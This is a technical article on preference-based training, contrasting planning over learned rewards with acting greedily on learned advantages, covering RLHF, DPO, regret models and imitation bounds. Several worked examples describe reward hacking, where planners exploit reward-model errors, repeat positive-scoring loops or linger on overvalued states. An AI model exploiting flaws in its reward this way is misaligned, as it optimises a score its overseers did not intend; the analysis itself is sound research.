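# Planning over learned rewards or acting greedily on learned judgments in systems trained from human preferences

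## Two ways to act on learned human judgments

Learning from human preferences is a family of methods for training AI systems when nobody can write down the exact goal. A person watches two short clips of a robot, or reads two answers from a chatbot, and marks the better one. Many such labels shape what the system does. For language models, the best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

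Designers can use the labels in two ways. A system can learn a score for outcomes and search for actions that lead to high scores, which is planning over a learned reward. Or it can learn which actions people judge good in a given situation and take the one it predicts they would rate highest, which is acting greedily on a learned judgment. Approval-directed agents, which take whatever action an overseer would rate highest, are a well-known proposal of the greedy kind. Similarly, a new cook could learn to taste a finished dish as the customers would and experiment until it tastes right, or learn what to do at each moment, such as when to salt and when to turn down the heat.

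A system that plans over learned rewards may find a good strategy that nobody would have taught it, but it may also find one that scores well and causes harm. A system that acts greedily on learned judgments of actions is unlikely to do either, but errors in those judgments directly affect what it does.

### States, rewards and advantages

Both designs are described in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward. The state is the system's current situation, and an action is something it can do there. For a robot, the state might be the position and speed of every joint, and an action might be a command to the motors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) defines a language model's state as the text so far and an action as the next token (a word or part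 of one). The action's only effect is to add that token to the text.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward is a number for a single step, and the return is the sum of rewards from the current step to the last. In a board game, the reward comes from who wins. Ordinary text generation has no such signal, so designers train a reward model, which is a function fitted to human preferences that scores outcomes, steps or whole responses.

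Two settings determine how much future rewards count. The horizon is the number of steps whose rewards are included in the calculation. The discount, γ, is a number from 0 to 1, and a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the system is myopic. With γ = 1, delay does not reduce a reward, so in Sun and van der Schaar's example, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is as good as a correct answer of 300.

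A reward covers one step and leaves out what an action makes possible later. Three further quantities fill that gap. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, define them without a discount:

V(s) = expected return from state s onward, under a given policy

Q(s, a) = expected value of [reward for action a + V(next state)]

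A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the value of a state, Q the value of an action, and A the advantage. Under the best possible policy, V(s) equals the Q of the best action in s, so that action has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative one. The advantage then measures how much worse an action is than the best one available.

Whether acting greedily is short-sighted depends on which quantity the system maximizes. Choosing the action with the highest immediate reward ignores everything after the current step, but choosing the one with the highest optimal advantage is optimal, because the advantage already accounts for future rewards. Knox and colleagues argue this by treating the optimal advantages as rewards. The highest reward available in every state is then zero, so the highest total obtainable from any later state is also zero, and looking further ahead cannot change which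 action is best.

### From comparisons to scores

People give comparisons, and a reward model has to produce numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%.

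A designer fits the reward model by adjusting r to make the labels people gave as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the labelled pairs. A pair that the model ranks correctly by one point has a loss of 0.31, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by one point has a loss of 1.31, so large mistakes affect the fit most.

Only the gaps between scores affect the predicted labels, so the scores have no natural zero. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any fixed amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves the predicted labels unchanged.

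The usual method scores a clip of several steps by summing its rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible play. If so, the same fitting procedure yields advantages.

### From scores to behaviour

A designer with a reward model still needs a policy. Pushing for the highest score without limit is risky, because the labels cover only the sorts of response that people actually compared, and the scores may be badly wrong elsewhere. The common remedy is to start from a reference policy π₀, usually a pretrained or cloned one, and to charge the new policy π for moving away from it. In the notation of Rafailov and colleagues, for a prompt x and a response y that π produces, the aim is to

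maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward. The second contains the KL divergence, which is the average, over the responses that π produces, of log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)]. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that π₀ seldom gives. The number β sets the price of moving. This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

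The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(reward/β). Dividing by Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, with scores of 3 and 2, and β is 1. The formula multiplies the odds of the better answer by e, about 2.7, so the new policy gives it 73% of the time. The average score rises from 2.5 to 2.73, and subtracting the KL penalty of 0.11 leaves 2.62. Always giving the better answer would raise the average to 3, but the penalty would be 0.69, leaving 2.31. If β drops to 0.25, the penalty for departing from the reference policy is weaker, and the share of the better answer rises to 98%.

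The formula only reweights responses that the reference policy π₀ already gives, so a response with zero probability under π₀ stays at zero however high its score. But a response that π₀ gives once in a hundred times can become the most likely one if its score is high and β is small, even if the score is wrong.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which for text is too many to add up. Much of the difference between methods is in how they avoid computing this sum. Reinforcement learning approaches the solution gradually during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the formula so that Z(x) cancels and a designer can fit the policy directly to the labels.

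### Three separate questions

These methods can differ in what the system learns, when the optimization happens, and how many steps ahead the system looks. These properties can vary largely independently, but discussions of the methods tend to conflate them.

The system may learn a score for outcomes or a judgment of actions. Sun and van der Schaar distinguish imitation learning, which copies expert behaviour directly, from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would produce that behaviour if maximized. Their further claim that only reward models make optimization at run time possible seems slightly too strong, because a policy trained directly on preference labels still contains an implicit score. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes emulated fine-tuning, which derives a token-by-token reward from a pair of language models and uses it to steer a third.

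*Alignment-Aware Decoding* separates methods by timing. Some change a model's parameters in training, and others leave the parameters alone and steer the output at run time. Research on planning makes a similar distinction. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a decision-time planner uses its model of the world to choose better actions while it is acting, and a background planner uses the model to improve itself when it is not. Their solutions also differ. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020) contrasts a temporary, local solution for some states with the global solution that reinforcement learning typically stores for all of them.

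How far ahead a system looks depends on what counts as a step. According to *From r to Q* (2024), DPO originally treats a whole answer as a single action with a single reward and nothing afterwards, but it can also be derived with each token as an action. Knox and colleagues point out that the usual training for chatbots treats each reply as a self-contained problem, which amounts to setting γ to 0 across the turns of a dialogue. Such a chatbot has a long horizon over the tokens of its reply but doesn't take later turns of the conversation into account.

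The horizon used in training or search also need not match how far ahead the network plans internally. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns agents that learn to plan at run time although their designers built no planner into them.

The table places the main methods on these three axes. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning that raises the probability of the actions demonstrators took. Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes best-of-n as widely used and notes that it can exploit flaws in the reward model.

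| Method | What it learns | When optimization happens | How far ahead it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | A policy, from demonstrations | In training | No search; any foresight is the demonstrator's |
| Direct preference optimization | A policy, with an implicit score for responses | In training | One step, if a whole response is one action |
| Reinforcement learning against a reward model | A reward model, then a policy | In training | As far as the discount allows; for chatbots, often one reply |
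| Greed on a learned advantage | A judgment of each action | In training, with a simple comparison at run time | One step; the judgment covers the rest |
| Best-of-n | A reward model, alongside an existing policy | At run time | To the end of each response, with one choice among n |
| Multi-step planning | A reward model, often with a model of the world | At run time, afresh at every step | A set number of steps |

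Some methods fall between the last two rows. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) contrasts best-of-n with tree search, which explores a branching set of possible continuations during generation. Tree search uses much more computation, and wastes much of it when it devotes an equal amount to every level of the tree.

Multi-step planning uses the same mathematics as the other methods, although it comes from robotics and they mostly appear in work on language models. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studies a robot planner that starts from the plan a cloned policy would follow and makes many random variations on it, by default 256 sequences of 20 actions each. The planner simulates every sequence, adds up the learned rewards along it, and gives the sequence a weight proportional to exp(total/λ), where λ is a temperature. It then carries out the first action of the weighted average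 and begins again from the new state. These weights solve the KL-penalized objective, with λ as β and the set of random variations as the reference policy. As λ falls towards zero, all the weight goes to the top-scored sequence, and the planner is doing best-of-n over plans. The strength of the search is therefore adjustable, and a planner with a high λ hardly departs from the policy it started from.

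### A two-step example

A small example shows how the two designs differ and how each fails. A system chooses between two actions, Careful and Quick. Careful gives a reward of 0 now and 3 at the next step, while Quick gives 1 now and 1 at the next step.

A system that is greedy on reward compares the immediate rewards, 0 for Careful and 1 for Quick, so it picks Quick and finishes with a total of 2. A planner compares the totals, 3 for Careful and 2 for Quick, and picks Careful. A system that is greedy on advantage also picks Careful, even though it compares only the two current actions. The value of the starting state is 3, so Careful has an advantage of 3 − 3 = 0 and Quick has an advantage of 2 − 3 = −1. These advantages already account for future rewards, so the system does not have to look ahead when it acts.

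The planner's choice depends on its discount factor, γ. Careful is worth 3γ and Quick is worth 1 + γ, so a planner with γ below 0.5 also picks Quick.

Suppose the learned reward contains a mistake. After Quick, the system can also take an odd action that is truly worth −2 but that the reward model scores at 5. The planner prefers Quick followed by the odd action, with a learned total of 6, to Careful's 3, even though the true total is −1. A system that acts greedily on the same faulty reward takes the same two actions, because Quick has the higher immediate reward and the odd action then has the highest score. A bad score can therefore mislead a system without foresight, but a system with foresight will also accept a lower immediate reward to reach one. If Quick's immediate reward were −1, the reward-greedy system would avoid it, while the planner would still choose it, for a learned total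 of 4 against 3. Planning also examines far more candidates. With ten possible actions and five steps, a greedy system compares ten options at a time, while an exhaustive planner compares 100,000 sequences, any of which might contain the reward model's worst error.

The KL penalty softens this without curing it. Treat each two-step plan as a single response, and suppose the reference policy picks Careful half the time, Quick with the ordinary second step 49% of the time, and Quick with the odd action 1% of the time. Its true average is 2.47. The reweighting formula then gives the following averages:

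| Policy | Share of odd plans | Average learned total | Average true total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 2.54 | 2.47 |
| β = 5 | 2% | 2.62 | 2.48 |
| β = 1 | 23% | 3.48 | 1.88 |
| β = 0.5 | 88% | 5.62 | −0.52 |

A little optimization helps very slightly, but more does harm even as the learned score keeps rising. This is called overoptimization, or reward hacking when a system exploits a flaw in the score. The share of odd plans in the reference policy is invented, and the decline would start later if odd plans were rarer or the scoring error were smaller. But the pattern also occurs outside this example. When Bakshi and Bose made their planner search harder on a simulated running robot, the true return fell if the planner used a reward model fitted to crowd-sourced labels and rose if it used the true reward.

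A greedy system can fail when a judgment is wrong, even if all the rewards are correct. Suppose a judge rates Careful at −1.5 instead of the correct 0. The system picks Quick, which is rated −1, and finishes with 2. A planner with the correct rewards still gets 3 because it doesn't use the judge's ratings. The greedy system loses only one point here, compared with four for the planner's error, but that difference depends on the numbers in the example. If a judge badly overrates an action with terrible consequences, a greedy system can choose that action.

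Whether acting greedily on learned judgments protects against the odd action depends on where the judge makes a mistake. Suppose the judge rates Careful and Quick correctly and would overrate the odd action only after seeing the state that follows Quick. The mistake is then harmless, because the system picks Careful and never reaches that state. But if the judge already believes at the start that the odd action is worth 5, they will expect a total of 6 from Quick, and will rate Quick at 0 and Careful at −3. The greedy system then takes Quick and the odd action and ends with −1, as the planner did.

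## What a preference label measures

When a person marks one of two clips as better, a designer has to decide what the mark means. If it means that more good things happened in the preferred clip, the learned function is a reward, and a system has to plan with it. If it means that the preferred clip contains better decisions, the learned function is an advantage, and a system only has to take the highest-scoring action. The labels look the same and the same fitting procedure works in both cases, so the designer can't tell from the training run which reading is right.

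### Reward or regret

Most work assumes the partial-return model, in which a label depends only on the rewards inside each clip:

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(Σ r over clip 1 − Σ r over clip 2)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed the regret model instead. The regret of a step is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action taken, which is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed:

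regret(clip) = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)] = −Σ A\*(s, a)

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

The stars mark values under the best possible policy. If chance plays no part, the values of the states in the middle cancel out, leaving

regret(clip) = V\*(first state) − [Σ r + V\*(last state)]

A labeller who follows this model therefore counts the rewards in the clip and also how much the system's position improved or worsened.

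In an example from Knox and colleagues' 2023 paper, a system loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. In one two-step clip the system takes the shortest route, and in another it moves away from the goal. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. But each step away loses two points, one for the step itself and one for undoing it, so the second clip has a regret of 4 and the first 0. The regret model predicts that 98% of labels will favour the first clip.

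The 2022 paper compares a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, which it hasn't yet hit, with one of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape is penalized within the clip, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the car that is about to crash. The models also differ when outcomes depend on luck. A winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but buying it has the same regret as buying a losing one.

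The two models agree when both clips start in the same state, both run to the end of the task, and the task involves no chance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore uses whole runs when it simulates human labels from summed reward, arguing that such labels do not match human judgments on short clips.

### Which model fits people

Knox and colleagues tested the partial-return and regret models in 2022 on a delivery game played on a 10 × 10 grid. They taught people the rules and rewards, showed them pairs of clips, and kept 1,812 labels from 50 people. The prediction loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the label the person chose. Regret fits better, but both models leave most of the variation unexplained. With small sets of labels, reward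 functions learned under the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned under partial return, but with large sets both models led to it.

People's labels also depend on how designers ask for them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to move people towards each model in versions of the same game. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret, trained people to calculate it, or reworded the question. Some people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?"

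| Attempt | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number for each clip | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training, then labelling in the same game | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training, then labelling in a different game | Clear shift | No shift |
| Rewording the question | Small shift | No significant shift |

Displaying the number is only a proof of concept, because it requires the true reward function, which designers don't have in practice. The other groups had only nine or ten people each. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Training also had less room to change people's labels, because in the new game untrained people's labels already fitted the regret model better than trained people's labels fitted partial return. So regret looks like the better default for this sort of task.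 But these were small games whose rewards the experimenters had taught, and it's unclear how far the result applies to people comparing essays or code.

Researchers still use both models. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats them as the two mainstream options. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to chatbot training, arguing that people judge a response against better ones they can imagine.

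### Planning on an advantage by mistake

Knox and colleagues (2023) analyze what happens when people label by regret but a designer assumes they label by partial return. The designer tries to fit a reward model but gets an approximate advantage function, then passes it to a planner.

If the learned advantage is exact, the mistake does no harm, because the best score in every state is zero and looking ahead cannot change the choice. Their theorem holds for any reward function with this property. The value of every state is then zero, and

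Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · 0 = r(s, a)

A planner and a greedy system therefore choose the same actions, whatever the discount.

A planner given a learned advantage uses unnecessary computation, and perhaps trial and error in the environment, to find an action that it could find by comparing the available actions' advantages once. Mistaking the advantage for a reward does have a small benefit, because an advantage gives immediate feedback on every move. In 100 gridworlds, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm needed less experience with a learned advantage as its reward than with the true reward. Still, a designer who accepts the regret model can skip the planner, or can also skip learning advantages and fit a policy directly to the labels, as in contrastive preference learning.

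Advantages learned in practice contain errors, and one kind comes from the fitting itself. Labels on clips of equal length determine only the differences between scores, so the score of every step can be too high or too low by the same amount. In the task where each step loses a point, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. If the fitted scores are 1.5 too high, they become 1.5 and −0.5. A greedy system still heads for the goal, because the step towards it still scores higher. But stepping away and back now earns 1 point per round trip, so a planner that doesn't discount the future will do this forever.

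If the scores are too low, the planner is biased toward ending the task. On a patrol that should continue indefinitely, scores of −0.5 per step would make it end the task any way it could, even one that scores badly. An undiscounted planner never finishes if at least one loop, meaning a sequence of steps that returns to its starting state, has a positive total score. If every loop has a negative total, it always finishes when it can. A bias toward continuing or finishing hurts the planner when it conflicts with the task, but it can help when it fits the task and errors in the scores would have misled a greedy system.

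Knox and colleagues tested this prediction in 90 small gridworlds. In 60 of them the best behaviour was to finish, and in 30 it was to go on forever. They varied the number of labels, the length of the clips and whether the labels contained noise, which gave 1,080 runs. Planning and acting greedily performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the difference was in the predicted direction, and in the remaining two both systems were close to optimal. The differences disappeared when the researchers shifted the scores so that the best action in every state scored exactly zero. The regret model generated the labels, so the experiment shows what happens if people label by regret but doesn't test whether they do.

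A partial remedy is to let clips run past the end of the task. The system then stays in a finished state where every further step has a reward of zero, which provides a reference point for the other scores. In 30 larger gridworlds, adding these steps greatly improved planners, which had done poorly without them, but hardly changed greedy systems. The best score in each state moved towards zero but didn't reach it. Knox and colleagues warn that planners often keep some bias for or against finishing the task, and the researchers could not say what determines its direction.

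A planner can fail more badly if the learned function scores states instead of actions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a system that leaves a common state, passes through a stepping stone where it loses 1 point per step, collects a prize and returns to the common state, where it usually has to wait a long time. It can also stay on the stepping stone. Suppose the prize is worth 100 points and a round trip takes about 100 steps, so the best policy earns about 1 point per step. People value the stepping stone because it leads to the prize, so suppose its learned score is 5. Under the learned scores, staying there earns 5 per step and going round earns about 1, so the planner stays. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible.

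Marklund and colleagues prove that standard reward learning can produce this kind of score when people's choices reflect the future they expect. A greedy system would avoid the trap in this example, because it would compare 5 for staying with 100 for moving on. An exact advantage would also avoid it, even in a planner, because it subtracts the value of the current state, so staying in a promising place earns nothing extra.

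### Feedback on one action at a time

Researchers had seen these loops earlier, in systems that people trained by praising or punishing single actions. In TAMER, a person watches a system act and presses keys to reward or punish it. The system learns to predict this feedback and takes the action with the highest predicted value, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) explains that the method relies on the trainer to consider each action's long-term effects. In a simulated gridworld, TAMER did badly when the feedback was only the immediate reward.

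In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone studied what happens when a system treats feedback from human trainers as ordinary reward and plans ahead. Of 46 people who had trained systems to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Because of this imbalance, a system is likely to find a sequence of actions it can repeat for a positive total reward.

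They then took feedback models from 19 of the car trainers and varied the discount factor. All 19 models produced the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. The systems collected more predicted reward than before but failed at the task. These trainers had taught a short-sighted system and might have adapted their feedback to it, so in a further experiment 42 people trained a gridworld robot that used one of five discount factors from the start. Success again fell as the discount factor rose, and 35 of the 42 feedback models contained a loop with positive total predicted reward.

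The success of the short-sighted systems is better evidence that the feedback contained foresight than the loops are, since indiscriminate praise would also create loops. The car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed, which includes driving away from its goal. A system that responds just to immediate praise can learn this only if the trainer praises moves that help later. MONA, a more recent training method, similarly divides the work between a short-sighted system and a far-sighted overseer.

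In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found that far-sighted learning could work if the task continued after the system reached the goal, because finishing then no longer ended the praise. But the problem returned when the system updated its estimates mostly for states near its current one, as learners in large environments often must.

TAMER also assumes that an action deserves the same feedback whenever it occurs. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog. The dog behaved badly, acceptably or well for two rounds, then always took the same acceptable route in the third. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the first step of that route at 9.8 on average if the dog had behaved badly, −18.3 if acceptably and −10.8 if well. They were judging the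 step against what they expected from that dog.

This looks like an advantage measured against the system's current policy rather than the best one, so it can be positive, and it shrinks towards zero as the system adopts the action. MacGlashan and colleagues built a method called COACH that treats each piece of feedback as an estimate of this advantage and adjusts the policy accordingly. They used it to teach five behaviours to a physical robot. The finding matters for a system that stores judgments and follows them greedily, because praise that a mediocre action earned early in training may be out of date by the end.

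### The score behind a chatbot

The discount of zero that chatbot training usually applies across the turns of a conversation is hard to justify under the partial-return model, because a conversation is a task with many steps and its rewards should add up. The designer can't infer the right discount from the labels either. Each label compares single replies, and the partial return of a single step is just its reward, so training would produce the same reward model whatever the discount.

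Knox and colleagues point out that the regret model removes the difficulty. If people judge a reply by how good a decision it was, the learned score is an advantage, and the system can correctly choose the highest-scoring reply without planning over later turns. For example, when a user asks for help with a vague legal problem, a labeller may prefer a reply that asks a clarifying question, although it contains no help yet, because the conversation will go better afterwards. The reply's score already includes that later benefit. The training code is the same whether its output is interpreted as a reward or an advantage.

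Knox and colleagues treat the whole reply as a single large action because the user doesn't respond until it is complete. They regard token-by-token training as a way of searching for that action.

This reading explains why a method with an apparently arbitrary discount works, but it doesn't establish that labellers think about later turns. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, the differences between preference models mostly disappear when each decision is a single step, so ordinary chatbot labels are poor evidence for either model. The distinction matters if a designer wants the chatbot to plan across a conversation. Adding up advantages as if they were rewards would bring back the errors described above, such as a preference for prolonging conversations or for ending them. Learning a true reward under the regret model would avoid this, but the known method has to re-estimate the best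 possible behaviour each time the reward model changes, which is difficult at the scale of a language model.

### What the regret model leaves out

The regret model assumes that people can recognize the best behaviour, which is less likely in tasks where they lack expertise. *SP3O* (2026) proposes the weaker assumption that a labeller understands what is likely to follow from the policy being judged, but not necessarily from the best policy.

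The regret model also leaves out attitudes to risk. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) compares a learner that assumes people maximize expected utility with one based on cumulative prospect theory, which models how people depart from expected utility when outcomes are uncertain. When simulated teachers followed prospect theory, the expected-utility learner chose worse actions, probably because fitting their attitude to risk distorted the reward it learned. When the teachers did maximize expected utility, the simpler expected-utility learner did better.

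People can also be wrong about how the world works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. A person who believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right may prefer a clip in which it moves left, even though that way is a dead end. A designer who knows the true layout, assumes the person does too, and uses the regret model will infer a large reward at the left edge.

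Their alternative, the bootstrapped return, adds the labeller's own estimate of the future to the rewards in the clip:

| Model | Score of a clip | What it assumes about the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r | Ignores what happens after the clip |
| Regret | Σ A\* | Knows how the world works and what the best behaviour is |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r + V(last state) | Expects some future, rightly or wrongly |

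Fitting r and V separately puts the mistaken belief into V and leaves the goal in r. A planner with an accurate map can then discard V and head for the treasure. A system that greedily follows the person's judgments would go left, because those judgments include the mistake. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the separation works if people's preferences between clips are consistent with their preferences about the long run. In simulations, their method recovered the reward from choices based on false beliefs.

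## Learning a policy directly from demonstrations and preferences

Instead of learning a separate reward model, a designer can train a policy directly, with methods that range from copying demonstrations to fitting the policy to preference labels. The policy then needs no planner at run time. These methods can still fail, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit.

### Copying demonstrations

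Behaviour cloning treats each demonstrated step as a labelled example. The designer adjusts the policy to minimize the average of

−log π(a | s)

over the demonstrators' states s and actions a. A policy that gives the demonstrated action a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11 on that step, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of 2.30. Language-model pretraining uses the same loss, with the next token as the action.

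Unlike an ordinary classifier, a cloned policy affects what it has to respond to next. If it lets a car drift towards the edge of the road, it soon faces views that no demonstrator produced, and it may drift further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors can compound and derived a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it for a clone that picks the wrong action with probability ε in the expert's states, in a task of T steps that each cost at most 1:

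clone's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

In a task of T steps, a cloned policy has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows 10 points of extra cost over 100 steps and 40 over 200. On some tasks, the extra cost does grow quadratically.

In their remedy, DAgger, the designer runs the current policy, asks the expert what they would have done in each state it reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains. If the policy then errs with probability ε in the states it reaches itself, its total reward falls short of the expert's by at most uTε. The factor u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards, which is the size of the worst advantage measured against the expert's policy. When an expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and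 the shortfall grows only linearly with T.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, revised this picture. The quadratic result came from analysing a cruder loss that only counts wrong actions. For the log loss above, and an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, they proved that with probability 1 − δ

expert's expected return − clone's expected return ≤ 8R · log(2N/δ) / n

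where n is the number of demonstrations, N the number of candidate policies and R the range of the total reward. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a million candidates and 95% confidence, 1,400 demonstrations bring the bound down to a tenth of R, whether the task has 10 steps or 10,000.

The proof counts whole runs instead of single steps. Until the clone first departs from the expert, both pass through the same states, so a run is equally likely to contain a departure whichever of them is acting. A run with a departure loses at most R, however early the departure happens, and minimizing the log loss makes the probability of such a run shrink in proportion to 1/n.

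The length of the task can still matter through R. If every step can earn a point, R equals T, and the number of demonstrations needed grows linearly with length. It grows quadratically if the policy also has separate parameters for every step or, in the worst case, if the expert acts randomly. The candidate policies must also include the expert's, which nobody can guarantee when the expert is a person. Foster and colleagues met this condition in experiments by training neural networks to imitate expert networks of the same design. The shortfall didn't grow with length for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, but it did in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings required a more complex expert.

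They also compared two kinds of advice: what the expert would do, and how much worse each action would be than the expert's choice. In a two-step task they constructed, a small fixed number of episodes with the second kind was enough to match the expert's return, while the number of demonstrations needed for imitation could be made arbitrarily large. A learner may therefore easily find actions the expert rates highly, even when the expert's own choices are hard to copy. But the learner has to receive these judgments in states it reaches itself, and adding them to recordings of the expert gave no benefit.

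Imitation is harder for robots because a policy can only approximate a motor command, whereas it can match a token exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a cloned policy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert is smooth and deterministic and small disturbances die away without intervention. The result covers every algorithm that learns only from demonstrations and produces a similarly smooth, deterministic policy, so first inferring a reward from the demonstrations doesn't help.

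These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions. In simulations of one such case, Simchowitz and colleagues reduced the error with policies that commit to four or eight actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies this remedy and a second, more varied demonstrations.

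Even a perfect clone only does what its demonstrators did. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A language model should know about it but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. The model can learn from preference labels which human writing to imitate.

### Deriving direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the solution of the KL-penalized objective, π = π₀ · exp(r/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a known policy is best:

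r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two answers to the same prompt:

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

The designer minimizes the average of −log P over the labelled pairs. This is the usual reward-model loss with the policy in place of the reward model, and β log(π/π₀) acts as an implicit reward.

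Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards for a pair of answers are zero and the predicted preference is 50%. If β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 over the reference and lowers that of the rejected answer by 1, the implicit rewards become 0.2 and −0.1. The margin is then 0.3, and the predicted preference is σ(0.3), or 57%. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55.

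The chosen answer is already 7.4 times as likely as it was, and the rejected one 0.37 times as likely. A predicted preference of 95% requires a margin of 2.94, which means the odds between the two answers must change by a factor of about six trillion. This shows how far a small β lets a policy move, though the change is less extreme than it sounds for answers of several hundred tokens, because their probabilities are tiny.

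Each training step raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, weighted by β times the probability the model assigns to the wrong ordering. That probability is 43% in the example, and it would be 5% if the model assigned 95% to the correct ordering. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the language model could degenerate.

In the ideal case, DPO reaches the same policy as a reinforcement learner that optimizes this implicit reward with a KL penalty.

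### Log-probabilities as advantages

DPO's derivation treats a whole answer as one action. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, extended the idea to tasks with many steps by using the regret model, in which labels follow the sum of advantages in a clip. They add a bonus for randomness to the objective, weighted by a number α. A known result then links the best policy to its advantages:

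π\*(a | s) = exp(A\*(s, a)/α), so A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s)

The policy's log-probability can therefore stand in for the advantage in the regret model:

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ | sₜ) over clip 1 − the same sum over clip 2)

Suppose α and γ are both 1, and the policy gives the two actions in one clip probabilities of 50% and 50%, and the two actions in another clip probabilities of 50% and 10%. The log probabilities sum to −1.39 for the first clip and −3.00 for the second, so the model predicts that 83% of labels will favour the first clip. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions match the labels, without a reward model, value function or planner.

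This also removes the arbitrary constant in learned advantages that can mislead a planner, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to one. Hejna and colleagues prove that the learned log-probabilities are always the optimal advantages for some reward function. They also prove that, given unlimited labels that follow the regret model, the method finds the best policy for the labeller's reward. If a KL penalty replaces the randomness bonus and the clips being compared are single steps from the same state, the method becomes DPO.

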